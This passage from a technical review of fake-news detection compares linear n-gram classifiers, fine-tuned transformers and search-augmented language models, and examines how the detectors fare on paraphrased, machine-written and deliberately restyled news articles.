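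The labels explain some of these poor results. As with LIAR-New, Thibault and colleagues had two people review cases in which GPT-4 contradicted the label. For MM-COVID, the reviewers agreed that GPT-4's reasoning was valid in 39 of 70 such cases and invalid in three. For FEVER, they agreed that it was valid in 38 of 100 cases and invalid in 34. One FEVER claim says that Vietnam is a place, and GPT-4's reasoning against it was that Vietnam is a country. A fine-tuned classifier learns how a dataset's labellers treat such cases but a prompted model does not, so comparing the two by F1 favours the fine-tuned one.

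Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *ZoFia*, tried a more elaborate method on news articles from FakeNewsNet:

1. A small model extracts the names in the article, and the system selects the most important ones as search terms.
2. The system searches the web and Wikipedia for them.
3. Several copies of a language model examine the style, the plausibility of the content and the individual claims.
4. Two more copies argue for and against the article, and another one acts as judge. The debate continues until the judge can decide.

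The web search excluded PolitiFact, GossipCop and Snopes and allowed only pages from before the article's publication date, to keep the system from finding the fact-check that supplied the label. The models might still have memorized the fact-check during pretraining, because FakeNewsNet dates from 2018.

| Language model | PolitiFact, prompt only | PolitiFact, full system | GossipCop, prompt only | GossipCop, full system |
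|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 79.0% | 91.5% | 61.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.6% | 75.3% | 66.7% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.6% | 84.1% | 63.8% | 69.7% |

The table gives accuracies because the macro F1 scores reported for the prompted models are inconsistent with them. Wu and colleagues report a macro F1 of 40.2% for DeepSeek-v3 on PolitiFact, but with two classes and an accuracy of 79.0%, the lowest possible macro F1 is 44.1%. They may have counted replies without a clear verdict as a third class, which would lower the average. The reported rise in F1 from 40% to 88% therefore probably exaggerates the improvement.

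When Wu and colleagues removed all searches, accuracy on GossipCop fell from 79.0% to 71.4% for DeepSeek-v3 and from 69.7% to 62.7% for Qwen3-32B. Without searches, the analysis and debate still raised DeepSeek-v3's accuracy ten points above a plain prompt, but didn't improve Qwen3-32B's. With ReAct, a simpler search method, DeepSeek-v3 scored 74.7% on PolitiFact, which is lower than its score without any search, so a search tool helps only if the model uses the results well.

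Even 79% on GossipCop is not impressive. About 76% of the GossipCop articles in the original FakeNewsNet are real, so if the version that Wu and colleagues used has similar proportions, labeling every article real would score within three points of that. Evidence also helps little in predicting GossipCop's "real" labels, because they depend only on the article's source.

All these language models date from 2025 or earlier, and those released in 2026 are much stronger, so the scores are not a guide to what a current model can do. A builder considering one should test it on fact-checked articles published after the model's training data ends.

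### Small training sets in two competitions

In a shared task, the organisers hide the test labels and every team classifies the same items, which allows a fairer comparison than scores from separate papers. Two shared tasks from 2021 each had only about a thousand training articles.

*Overview of the Shared Task on Fake News Detection in Urdu* (Amjad, Butt and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition with 1,300 training articles and 300 test articles (100 fake and 200 real). Professional journalists wrote the fake articles by altering the facts in real ones, keeping the topic and length the same. The counts below were calculated from the published precision and recall.

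| System | Fakes caught | False alarms | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM on word trigrams | 40 | 13 | 67.9% |
| Convolutional network | 48 | 33 | 66.3% |
| Organisers' baseline: decision tree on bigrams | 45 | 32 | 65.1% |
| MuRIL, a transformer for Indian languages | 24 | 1 | 61.0% |
| SVM on character trigrams | 18 | 7 | 55.0% |
| BERT | 10 | 12 | 47.5% |
| RoBERTa for Urdu, small version | 12 | 33 | 44.9% |

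The linear SVM ranked first, and Amjad and colleagues conclude that classical models beat transformers on this task, but the ranking is weak evidence for that. The SVM classified 227 articles correctly and MuRIL 223, a difference that could easily be chance. MuRIL ranked lower mainly because it flagged so few articles as fake, and a lower threshold might have raised its macro F1. The SVM on character trigrams did worse than MuRIL. But BERT and the Urdu version of RoBERTa both classified fewer articles correctly than a program that calls everything real would, so a transformer is not a safe choice with this little Urdu data.

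The result also depended on the test articles. In the 2020 competition, the best system had a macro F1 of 90.7%. The organisers' paper on it, *Overview of the Shared Task on Fake News Detection in Urdu* (2022), describes their logistic regression on character bigrams as surprisingly good. For 2021, they added the old test set to the training data and collected new test articles from January to August of that year, and the best score fell by 23 points.

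HaCohen-Kerner, Manor and colleagues (2021) saw a similar drop with a single model. In *Detecting Fake News in URDU using Classical Supervised Machine Learning Methods*, they report that their SVM on character trigrams was 79.3% accurate on a test portion of the training release and 70.3% accurate in the competition. They also report that F1 fell from 83.2% to 55.0%, but these figures can't be the same measure. Macro F1 is never higher than accuracy when there are two classes, so the 83.2% must be the F1 for one class. They suspect that many of the new articles differed fundamentally in content from the training articles.

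N-grams did much worse in the other competition, CheckThat! 2021, which supplied about 900 articles labelled true, false, partially false or other. Ashraf, Butt and colleagues (2021) entered a logistic regression on word trigrams, described in *CIC at CheckThat! 2021*. It came tenth with a macro F1 of 38.9%, while the winner reached 83.8% and the runner-up 51.4%. Its accuracy on the team's own development set was 52.8%, and labelling every article false would have scored about 52%.

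The same team also entered a task to sort some of the articles into six topics, such as health and crime. With trigrams and a small neural network, they reached a macro F1 of 79.0%, nine points behind the winner. They did this with even less data and more labels, so word sequences are evidently a much better guide to an article's topic than to whether it is true.

Ashraf and colleagues also tried to enlarge the training set by inserting similar words into existing articles, which produced phrases such as "the lazy Superintendents dog". The added words did not help. The entry might have done better with single words, since Ahmed's experiments showed that longer n-grams do worse when there are few articles.

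The two competitions and the results of Khan and colleagues suggest that, with a small training set, a transformer has an advantage mainly in languages that its pretraining covered well. Even in those languages, the advantage may be much smaller when the fake articles imitate the real ones.

### Time, hardware and cost

Verma measured the linear models and DistilBERT on the same laptop. The last column describes the system Wu and colleagues built, with the smallest kind of model they could run themselves.

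| | Linear model | DistilBERT | Qwen3-32B with search and debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | About 12 seconds | About 6 minutes | None |
| Hardware | Ordinary processor | Laptop graphics card (3.9 GB used) | About 64 GB of memory for the weights alone |
| Size | 2 MB | 66 million weights | 32 billion weights |
| Work per article | 0.66 milliseconds | One pass through the network | Web searches and at least 400 word fragments of output |

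The linear model takes 12 seconds, nearly all of it spent converting 27,177 articles into TF-IDF values. The classifiers train in under half a second. DistilBERT takes about 30 times as long as the linear model, which hardly matters for a single run but adds up when training is repeated on many splits. Larger transformers need better hardware. Iceland used a high-end graphics card, and Khan and colleagues avoided the large version of BERT because it needed too much time and memory.

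The computation needed to use the model matters more than the computation needed to train it. In batches, the linear model classifies 3,002 articles a second, so a million articles take under six minutes. The debating system would have to generate at least 400 million word fragments for the same articles, and its F1 was still rising at 1,200 fragments per article. Wu and colleagues did not count the input, which includes the article and the search results, because they reasoned that much of it can be stored and reused.

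A company can also pay per request to use a language model instead of buying hardware. This is affordable for a few hundred articles a day, but not for a constant stream of millions of posts.

### Which model suits which job

Training a linear model on n-grams first makes sense, whatever the final choice. Training takes seconds, and the model's weights show whether the labels depend on a word like "york". The linear model may also be the best final choice when there are millions of items to sort or the language has no good pretrained model. In either case, the publishers and topics need to stay much the same, because word counts fail on new ones too.

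A fine-tuned transformer is worth using when it clearly beats a well-tuned linear model on publishers and topics missing from the training set. It is most likely to help with short text in a well-covered language, where single words carry little information. On LIAR and COVID-19 titles, transformers led by five to seven points. Anyone who deploys one should regularly label a few hundred recent items and reset the threshold, since a better threshold would have largely fixed DistilBERT's worst failure.

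A large language model with search is the natural choice for individual claims about new events, where no labelled examples exist and the answer depends on evidence. It can also quote its sources, so a fact-checker can verify the verdict. It is a poor choice for reproducing a particular organisation's ratings, because a prompted model hasn't been fine-tuned to follow that organisation's rating habits.

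A linear model can also screen articles before a language model or a person checks them. In the earlier example of 100,000 articles, Verma's linear model would flag 6,375 at its error rates on new topics. A language model with search, or a person, could then check only those. The linear model would miss 50 of the 1,000 fakes, and these would never be checked, so a builder might lower its threshold and accept more false alarms at the first stage.

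## Testing on reworded and machine-written news

If somebody rewrites a false article without changing its claims, it is still false. A classifier that detects falsehood should therefore give the same answer before and after, while one that relies on vocabulary or style may not. Testing on reworded articles is more direct than testing on a new publisher or topic, because that changes what the articles claim as well as how they are written. Language models have made these tests easier to run, but they have also made it easier for anyone spreading false stories to disguise them.

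### True and false text from the same language model

In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) used one language model, Grover, to generate both the true and the false text, so that the source of the text could not reveal its label. They started with CNN articles and questions about them. Grover answered each question in a sentence added to the end of the article, and the researchers removed the original sentence that contained the correct answer. They discarded the 29% of Grover's answers that made no sense and labelled the rest true or false.

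The detector was another version of Grover, fine-tuned on these examples. It got 71% right, compared with 51% for always giving the more common label. Part of this gain came from answer length rather than truthfulness. One false statement was enough to make an answer count as fake, so fake answers tended to be longer, and a classifier that used only length got 56%. When the false answers had at most ten words, the detector got 62%.

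Two volunteers also judged about 100 examples. The one who saw only the text had an F1 of 68%, close to the detector's 71%. The one who could look things up reached 84%.

For a second dataset, Schuster and colleagues reversed statements in New York Times articles. In the version with the fewest changes, a program deleted one "not" or "no" at random and inserted another where a negation was plausible according to a language model. The detector's accuracy was 53% on this version and 65% on the versions with six or ten changes. Even with ten changes, it identified only 47% of the altered articles.

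People did better with two changes, though the researchers had highlighted the negations for them. They recognised 91% of the original articles and 59% of the altered ones. The researchers then read the altered articles that people had missed and found that the added negation changed the meaning in only 60% of them. Some of the "fake" labels are therefore doubtful, and it would be unfair to expect any detector to score 100%.

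### Why a bag of words barely registers a deleted "not"

Schuster and colleagues did not test word counts on the altered articles, but a classifier using them would predictably do badly because word counts handle negation poorly. With the stop list Verma used for ISOT, an altered article and its original produce identical rows of counts, so any classifier trained on those counts must give both articles the same score.

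Keeping the stop words helps only a little. The alteration removes as many negations as it adds, so the single-word counts hardly change, and each reversed statement changes only a few word pairs in an article of several hundred words. Most measures of style wouldn't detect the alteration either, since sentence length, punctuation and readability stay almost the same.

### Spotting a machine is a different task from spotting a falsehood

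The same kind of detector did much better at recognising whether a person or a machine wrote the text. When Schuster and colleagues replaced the true answers with ones that people had supplied, accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. In another test, the detector was 95% accurate at telling articles written entirely by people from articles that ended with a single machine-written sentence.

Classifiers that use word counts can often identify machine-written news as well. *Seeing Through AI's Lens* (2024) ranked words by how well they separated human-written from machine-written news, and a logistic regression on the TF-IDF values of a small number of these words was highly accurate. Such a classifier would help against fake news only if honest publishers never used language models, because it would flag accurate reports drafted with one. It would also miss hoaxes written by people.

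A fake news classifier can also accidentally learn to recognise machine-written text. In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) took articles from FakeNewsNet and added fake ones that ChatGPT had written from the headlines and summaries of existing fake stories. People wrote all the real articles in the training set. The table shows the share of each kind of entertainment article that each of three classifiers labelled correctly. The last column is for real articles that ChatGPT had paraphrased.

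| Classifier | Real, by people | Fake, by people | Fake, by ChatGPT | Real, paraphrased by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, large version | 80.9% | 78.0% | 99.9% | 24.2% |
| BERT, large version | 87.4% | 70.1% | 99.4% | 52.6% |
| Logistic regression on style features | 77.1% | 47.3% | 95.8% | – |

RoBERTa labelled three quarters of the paraphrased real articles fake because every machine-written article in its training data was fake, so the rule that machine-written articles are fake always held. When Su and colleagues added paraphrased real articles to the training set, RoBERTa's accuracy on such articles rose from 24% to 91%. The share of human-written fakes it caught also rose, from 78% to 84%. The title of their paper is a little too general, since a detector trained on both real and fake machine-written articles would not have learned that rule.

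The logistic regression, which used style features, caught nearly all of the fakes written by ChatGPT but fewer than half of those written by people. Su and colleagues then kept only the features that did not differ between the two kinds of fake. This raised the share of human-written fakes caught to 54%, but overall accuracy fell from 74% to 71%.

Even recognising machine authorship works less well outside the training data. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (Xia, Stańczak and Roth, 2026) covers detectors trained on text from seven language models in four genres, including news. The detectors were almost perfect on text like their training data, but much worse on text from other models, genres or prompting styles. The losses correlated with changes in some of 80 linguistic features, such as verb tense and pronoun use, but no single feature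 explained them all.

In *Prompt-Induced Linguistic Fingerprints for LLM-Generated Fake News Detection*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) report a result that seems to contradict Schuster and colleagues. They instructed a language model to write fake news, then measured the probability it assigned to each word of an existing machine-written article. On average, the words of fake articles were more probable than those of real ones. The difference was statistically significant in 55% of 4,084 pairs from Su and colleagues' entertainment dataset, and in 72% when they used only the sentences that most influenced a classifier.

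The difference may come from how ChatGPT wrote the articles more than from whether they are true. If the real articles in these pairs are the paraphrases from that dataset, ChatGPT had to follow a source with its own names and details, but it wrote the fake articles freely from a headline and a summary. Text that a language model writes freely is probably more predictable to another language model. In Schuster and colleagues' first dataset, Grover produced the true and false answers in the same way, so the method could not have caused such a difference.

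### Word counts on paraphrased posts

Most tests on reworded news use transformers, but *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (Das and Dodge, 2025) also tested word-count classifiers. Das and Dodge had three language models paraphrase both the real and the fake items in a set of about 10,500 COVID-19 posts and articles. Pegasus is the oldest of the three models. The table gives accuracies for five of the 17 classifiers.

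| Classifier | Original text | Paraphrased by GPT | By Llama | By Pegasus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM on TF-IDF | 92.1% | 90.8% | 89.6% | 86.4% |
| Logistic regression on TF-IDF | 91.3% | 89.9% | 89.0% | 86.3% |
| Decision tree on TF-IDF | 84.6% | 80.7% | 78.5% | 78.6% |
| BERT | 93.0% | 92.2% | 90.2% | 87.7% |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 93.9% | 91.8% | 92.7% | 87.9% |

The SVM lost 5.7 points on the Pegasus paraphrases and BERT lost 5.3, so the word-count model was hardly more fragile than the transformer. This makes sense because a paraphrase of a post about vaccines still has to mention vaccines, and the names and topic words that survive often have the largest weights.

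Das and Dodge write that they tested the same set of detectors on both versions. That could mean the same trained models, or the same 17 types retrained on the paraphrases. If the detectors were retrained, the small losses would show how much information about the label remains after paraphrasing, but not how well the detectors handle a style they weren't trained on. In either case, real and fake items went through the same paraphraser, so the test does not show how the detectors would perform if someone disguised only the fakes.

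They ran the same comparison on LIAR with all six labels, but we can learn little from it about rewording because the SVM barely beat the 20.8% scored by always giving the most common label. It scored 23.8% on the original statements and between 22.6% and 25.9% on the paraphrases.

### Reversing a correlation between training and test

In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) designed a much harsher test, in which a feature that predicts one label in training predicts the opposite label in the test set. They tested seven detectors this way on 16 datasets, including Twitter15, Celebrity and FakeNewsAMT.

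In the first set of experiments, they used existing items without rewriting them. They used other programs to sort the items by sentiment, style, topic or how predictable the text was, and chose the training and test items on that basis. For sentiment, the training set might contain only negative fake items and positive real ones, and the test set only positive fakes and negative real ones. On Pheme, a collection of Twitter rumours, this split lowered the accuracy of DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, from 90% to 31%.

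The test set had 29 items, so the number of correct answers fell from 26 to 9. Other test sets were even smaller, and on several datasets accuracy did not fall at all. Choosing items by style can also change the proportion of fake to real items between training and testing, which may explain some of the largest falls. For example, if nearly all of a dataset's items are neutral in style, a training set of neutral fakes and subjective real items will be almost entirely fake, and a test set with the styles reversed will be almost entirely real.

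The second set of experiments avoids these problems because a language model rewrote every item in contrasting ways, for example once positively and once negatively. Wan and colleagues could then plant any correlation in the training set and reverse it in the test set. They tried each possible pairing and averaged the results. In the table, "general rewriting" means the contrast was between kinds of rewriting, such as a paraphrase and a longer news-style version. They trained a small network on fixed BERT representations of the text, and prompted Llama 3 with a question about each item without training it further.

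| What the rewriting changed | BERT | Llama 3, prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original text) | 78.1% | 58.8% |
| General rewriting | 17.3% | 54.8% |
| Sentiment | 9.1% | 52.6% |
| Tone (formal or informal) | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Word choice (simple or complex) | 7.0% | 56.9% |
| Apparent age of the author | 73.4% | 53.8% |
| Apparent gender of the author | 74.3% | 53.6% |

BERT scored far below 50% because it had learned the planted correlation, which points to the wrong label in these tests. A detector that had learned nothing would get about half the items right. The scores therefore don't show that rewording an article is enough to make a detector wrong four times out of five. Suppose BERT follows the planted feature on a share q of the items, getting all of those wrong, and classifies the others as well as it normally does. Its accuracy is then 78.1% × (1 − q), so a score of 17.3% implies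 that q is about 78%. For word choice, q would be 91%.

The last two rows are a control. Human readers could not tell which version was supposed to come from an older writer and which from a younger one, so there was hardly any feature to plant, and BERT lost only four or five points. In another check, detectors trained with planted sentiment became better at judging whether unrelated texts were positive or negative, without being trained to do so.

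None of the seven detectors uses word counts. A linear classifier on n-grams would presumably learn the planted features just as easily, especially word choice, which n-grams measure directly.

### Rewriting every article in the same way

Wan and colleagues also trained and tested the detectors on rewritten text without planting a correlation, and describe the changes in performance as minor, which is true on average. For DISC, a detector designed to ignore spurious patterns, general rewriting lowered the mean accuracy over the 16 datasets from 78% to about 75%. Accuracy was 15% when the planted correlation was reversed, so the reversal accounts for nearly all of that drop.

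FakeNewsAMT is an exception. DISC's accuracy there fell from 78% to 59%, and that of another detector, CATCH, fell from 93% to 59%. On Celebrity, DISC lost three points and CATCH lost ten. When a language model rewrites every article, the crowd workers' fakes and the journalists' reports end up in much the same prose. One would expect these drops if the detectors had mainly been separating amateur from professional writing, as the readability results suggested. The FakeNewsAMT test set has only 96 articles, but a third detector's accuracy also fell there, from 70% to 56%.

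Accuracy may instead have fallen because the language model altered the facts. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the longest kind of rewriting adds many invented details. But changing only the sentiment or tone also lowered DISC's accuracy on FakeNewsAMT to about 60%, and human judges who compared texts before and after rewriting were right 91% of the time about whether both versions stated the same facts.

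### Disguising fake news as reputable news

To test detectors against deliberate evasion, *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* (Wu, Guo and Hooi, 2023) used a language model to rewrite fake test articles in the style of a mainstream news organisation and real ones in the style of a tabloid. The training articles were unchanged, so the detectors could learn only the correlations already in the data. The table gives macro F1. LUN is Rashkin and colleagues' dataset of newswire, satire, hoaxes and propaganda.

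| Detector | Test articles | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Original | 87.4% | 74.1% | 82.1% |
| RoBERTa | Restyled | 76.2% | 71.0% | 52.5% |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | Original | 69.6% | 56.3% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | Restyled | 42.1% | 39.6% | 59.6% |
| SheepDog | Original | 88.4% | 75.8% | 93.0% |
| SheepDog | Restyled | 81.0% | 74.5% | 85.6% |

RoBERTa lost 3 points on GossipCop but 30 on LUN, where reliable and unreliable outlets write very differently. These losses are a better guide to real attacks than the scores below 20% in Wan and colleagues' experiments, because they occurred without anyone planting anything in the training data.

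GPT-3.5 lost 17 to 27 points, although prompted models lost little in the other study. Much of this difference is probably due to how Wan and colleagues averaged their results. A prompted model that tends to call sensational articles fake will do badly when the fakes are sober and well when they are sensational. Wan and colleagues averaged over both arrangements, so the two effects would largely cancel out, whereas Wu and colleagues used only the arrangement with sober fakes. Prompted models can therefore still be biased by style, even though they are immune to correlations planted in a training set they never see.

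### Training on reworded articles

The same rewriting can make detectors more robust. Wan and colleagues passed every article through a language model before both training and testing. They tried a paraphrase, a summary limited to the facts, and a version with neutral sentiment. These are BERT's accuracies when the planted correlation was reversed:

| What the rewriting changed | No remedy | Paraphrase | Factual summary | Neutral sentiment |
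|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rewriting | 17.3% | 38.8% | 44.1% | 29.9% |
| Sentiment | 9.1% | 14.7% | 40.0% | 34.9% |
| Tone | 8.8% | 58.6% | 55.9% | 57.1% |
| Word choice | 7.0% | 63.4% | 45.2% | 49.1% |

Wan and colleagues report improvements of up to 838%, relative to a starting accuracy of 6.8%. In the first two rows, even the best remedy leaves BERT below 50%, so it still relied on the planted feature for many items. Where the feature had little effect to remove, as with the author's apparent age, the remedies lowered accuracy by about two points. They also require a language model to process each new article, which would cancel most of the speed advantage of a linear classifier.

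SheepDog, the detector that Wu and colleagues built on RoBERTa, needs the language model only for training. For each training article, the language model writes one version in the tone of a reliable source and one in the tone of an unreliable source. The training objective adds three terms:

L = L(news) + L(style) + L(reasons)

The first term of the training loss penalises wrong labels on the original article. The second penalises differences between the predictions for the original and for its two rewritten versions. The third trains the network to predict the reasons a language model gave for an article being fake, such as a lack of credible sources. On restyled LUN articles, F1 rose from 52.5% to 85.6%. It was 53.3% without the rewritten versions and 84.8% without the reasons, so the rewritten versions account for almost all of the gain.

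SheepDog's improvement is good evidence that it depends less on style, but not that it detects falsehood. Restyling leaves the names and topics in place, and LUN labels articles by publisher, so a detector that ignored style could still do well on LUN by learning which subjects hoax sites often cover.

*MANTIS* (2026) extends this approach to changes in writing style, emotional intensity, and whether the text reads as public information or as an attempt to attract attention. For each of these three, a language model writes two versions that push in opposite directions. At every training step, the method picks whichever of the six versions the detector currently handles worst, and minimises a weighted average of the losses on that version and on the original. Two people checked 60 rewritten articles and found that 58 kept the factual claims.

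The paper measures how often at least one of three rewrites of an article turns a correct answer into a wrong one. For fine-tuned BERT on GossipCop, this happened to 17.8% of the articles it had classified correctly, although its accuracy on each kind of rewrite was at most 2.2 points lower than on the originals. Rewriting also turned some wrong answers into right ones, so average accuracy hides much of the instability. A low rate doesn't necessarily mean a model is good at detecting fake news, since a model that gives every article the same label would have a rate of zero.

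On GossipCop, SheepDog's rate was 8.6% (about 104 overturned articles) and the new method's was 5.1% (about 63). The comparison is uneven because the new detector starts from a much larger language model. But the same model had a rate of 9.1% when trained only on original articles and 8.9% when the method picked rewritten versions at random, so choosing the hardest version does seem to help. On PolitiFact, the best rates were 7.5% for the new method and 8.6% for an earlier detector designed to resist changes in sentiment, a difference of about one of the 90 test articles.

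Developers can run a small version of this test on any classifier. They can rewrite a few hundred test articles in both a sober and a sensational style, then check a sample by hand to confirm that the claims haven't changed. Counting how many predictions change in each direction is more informative than comparing accuracy scores, and the weights of a linear model will show which words caused each change.
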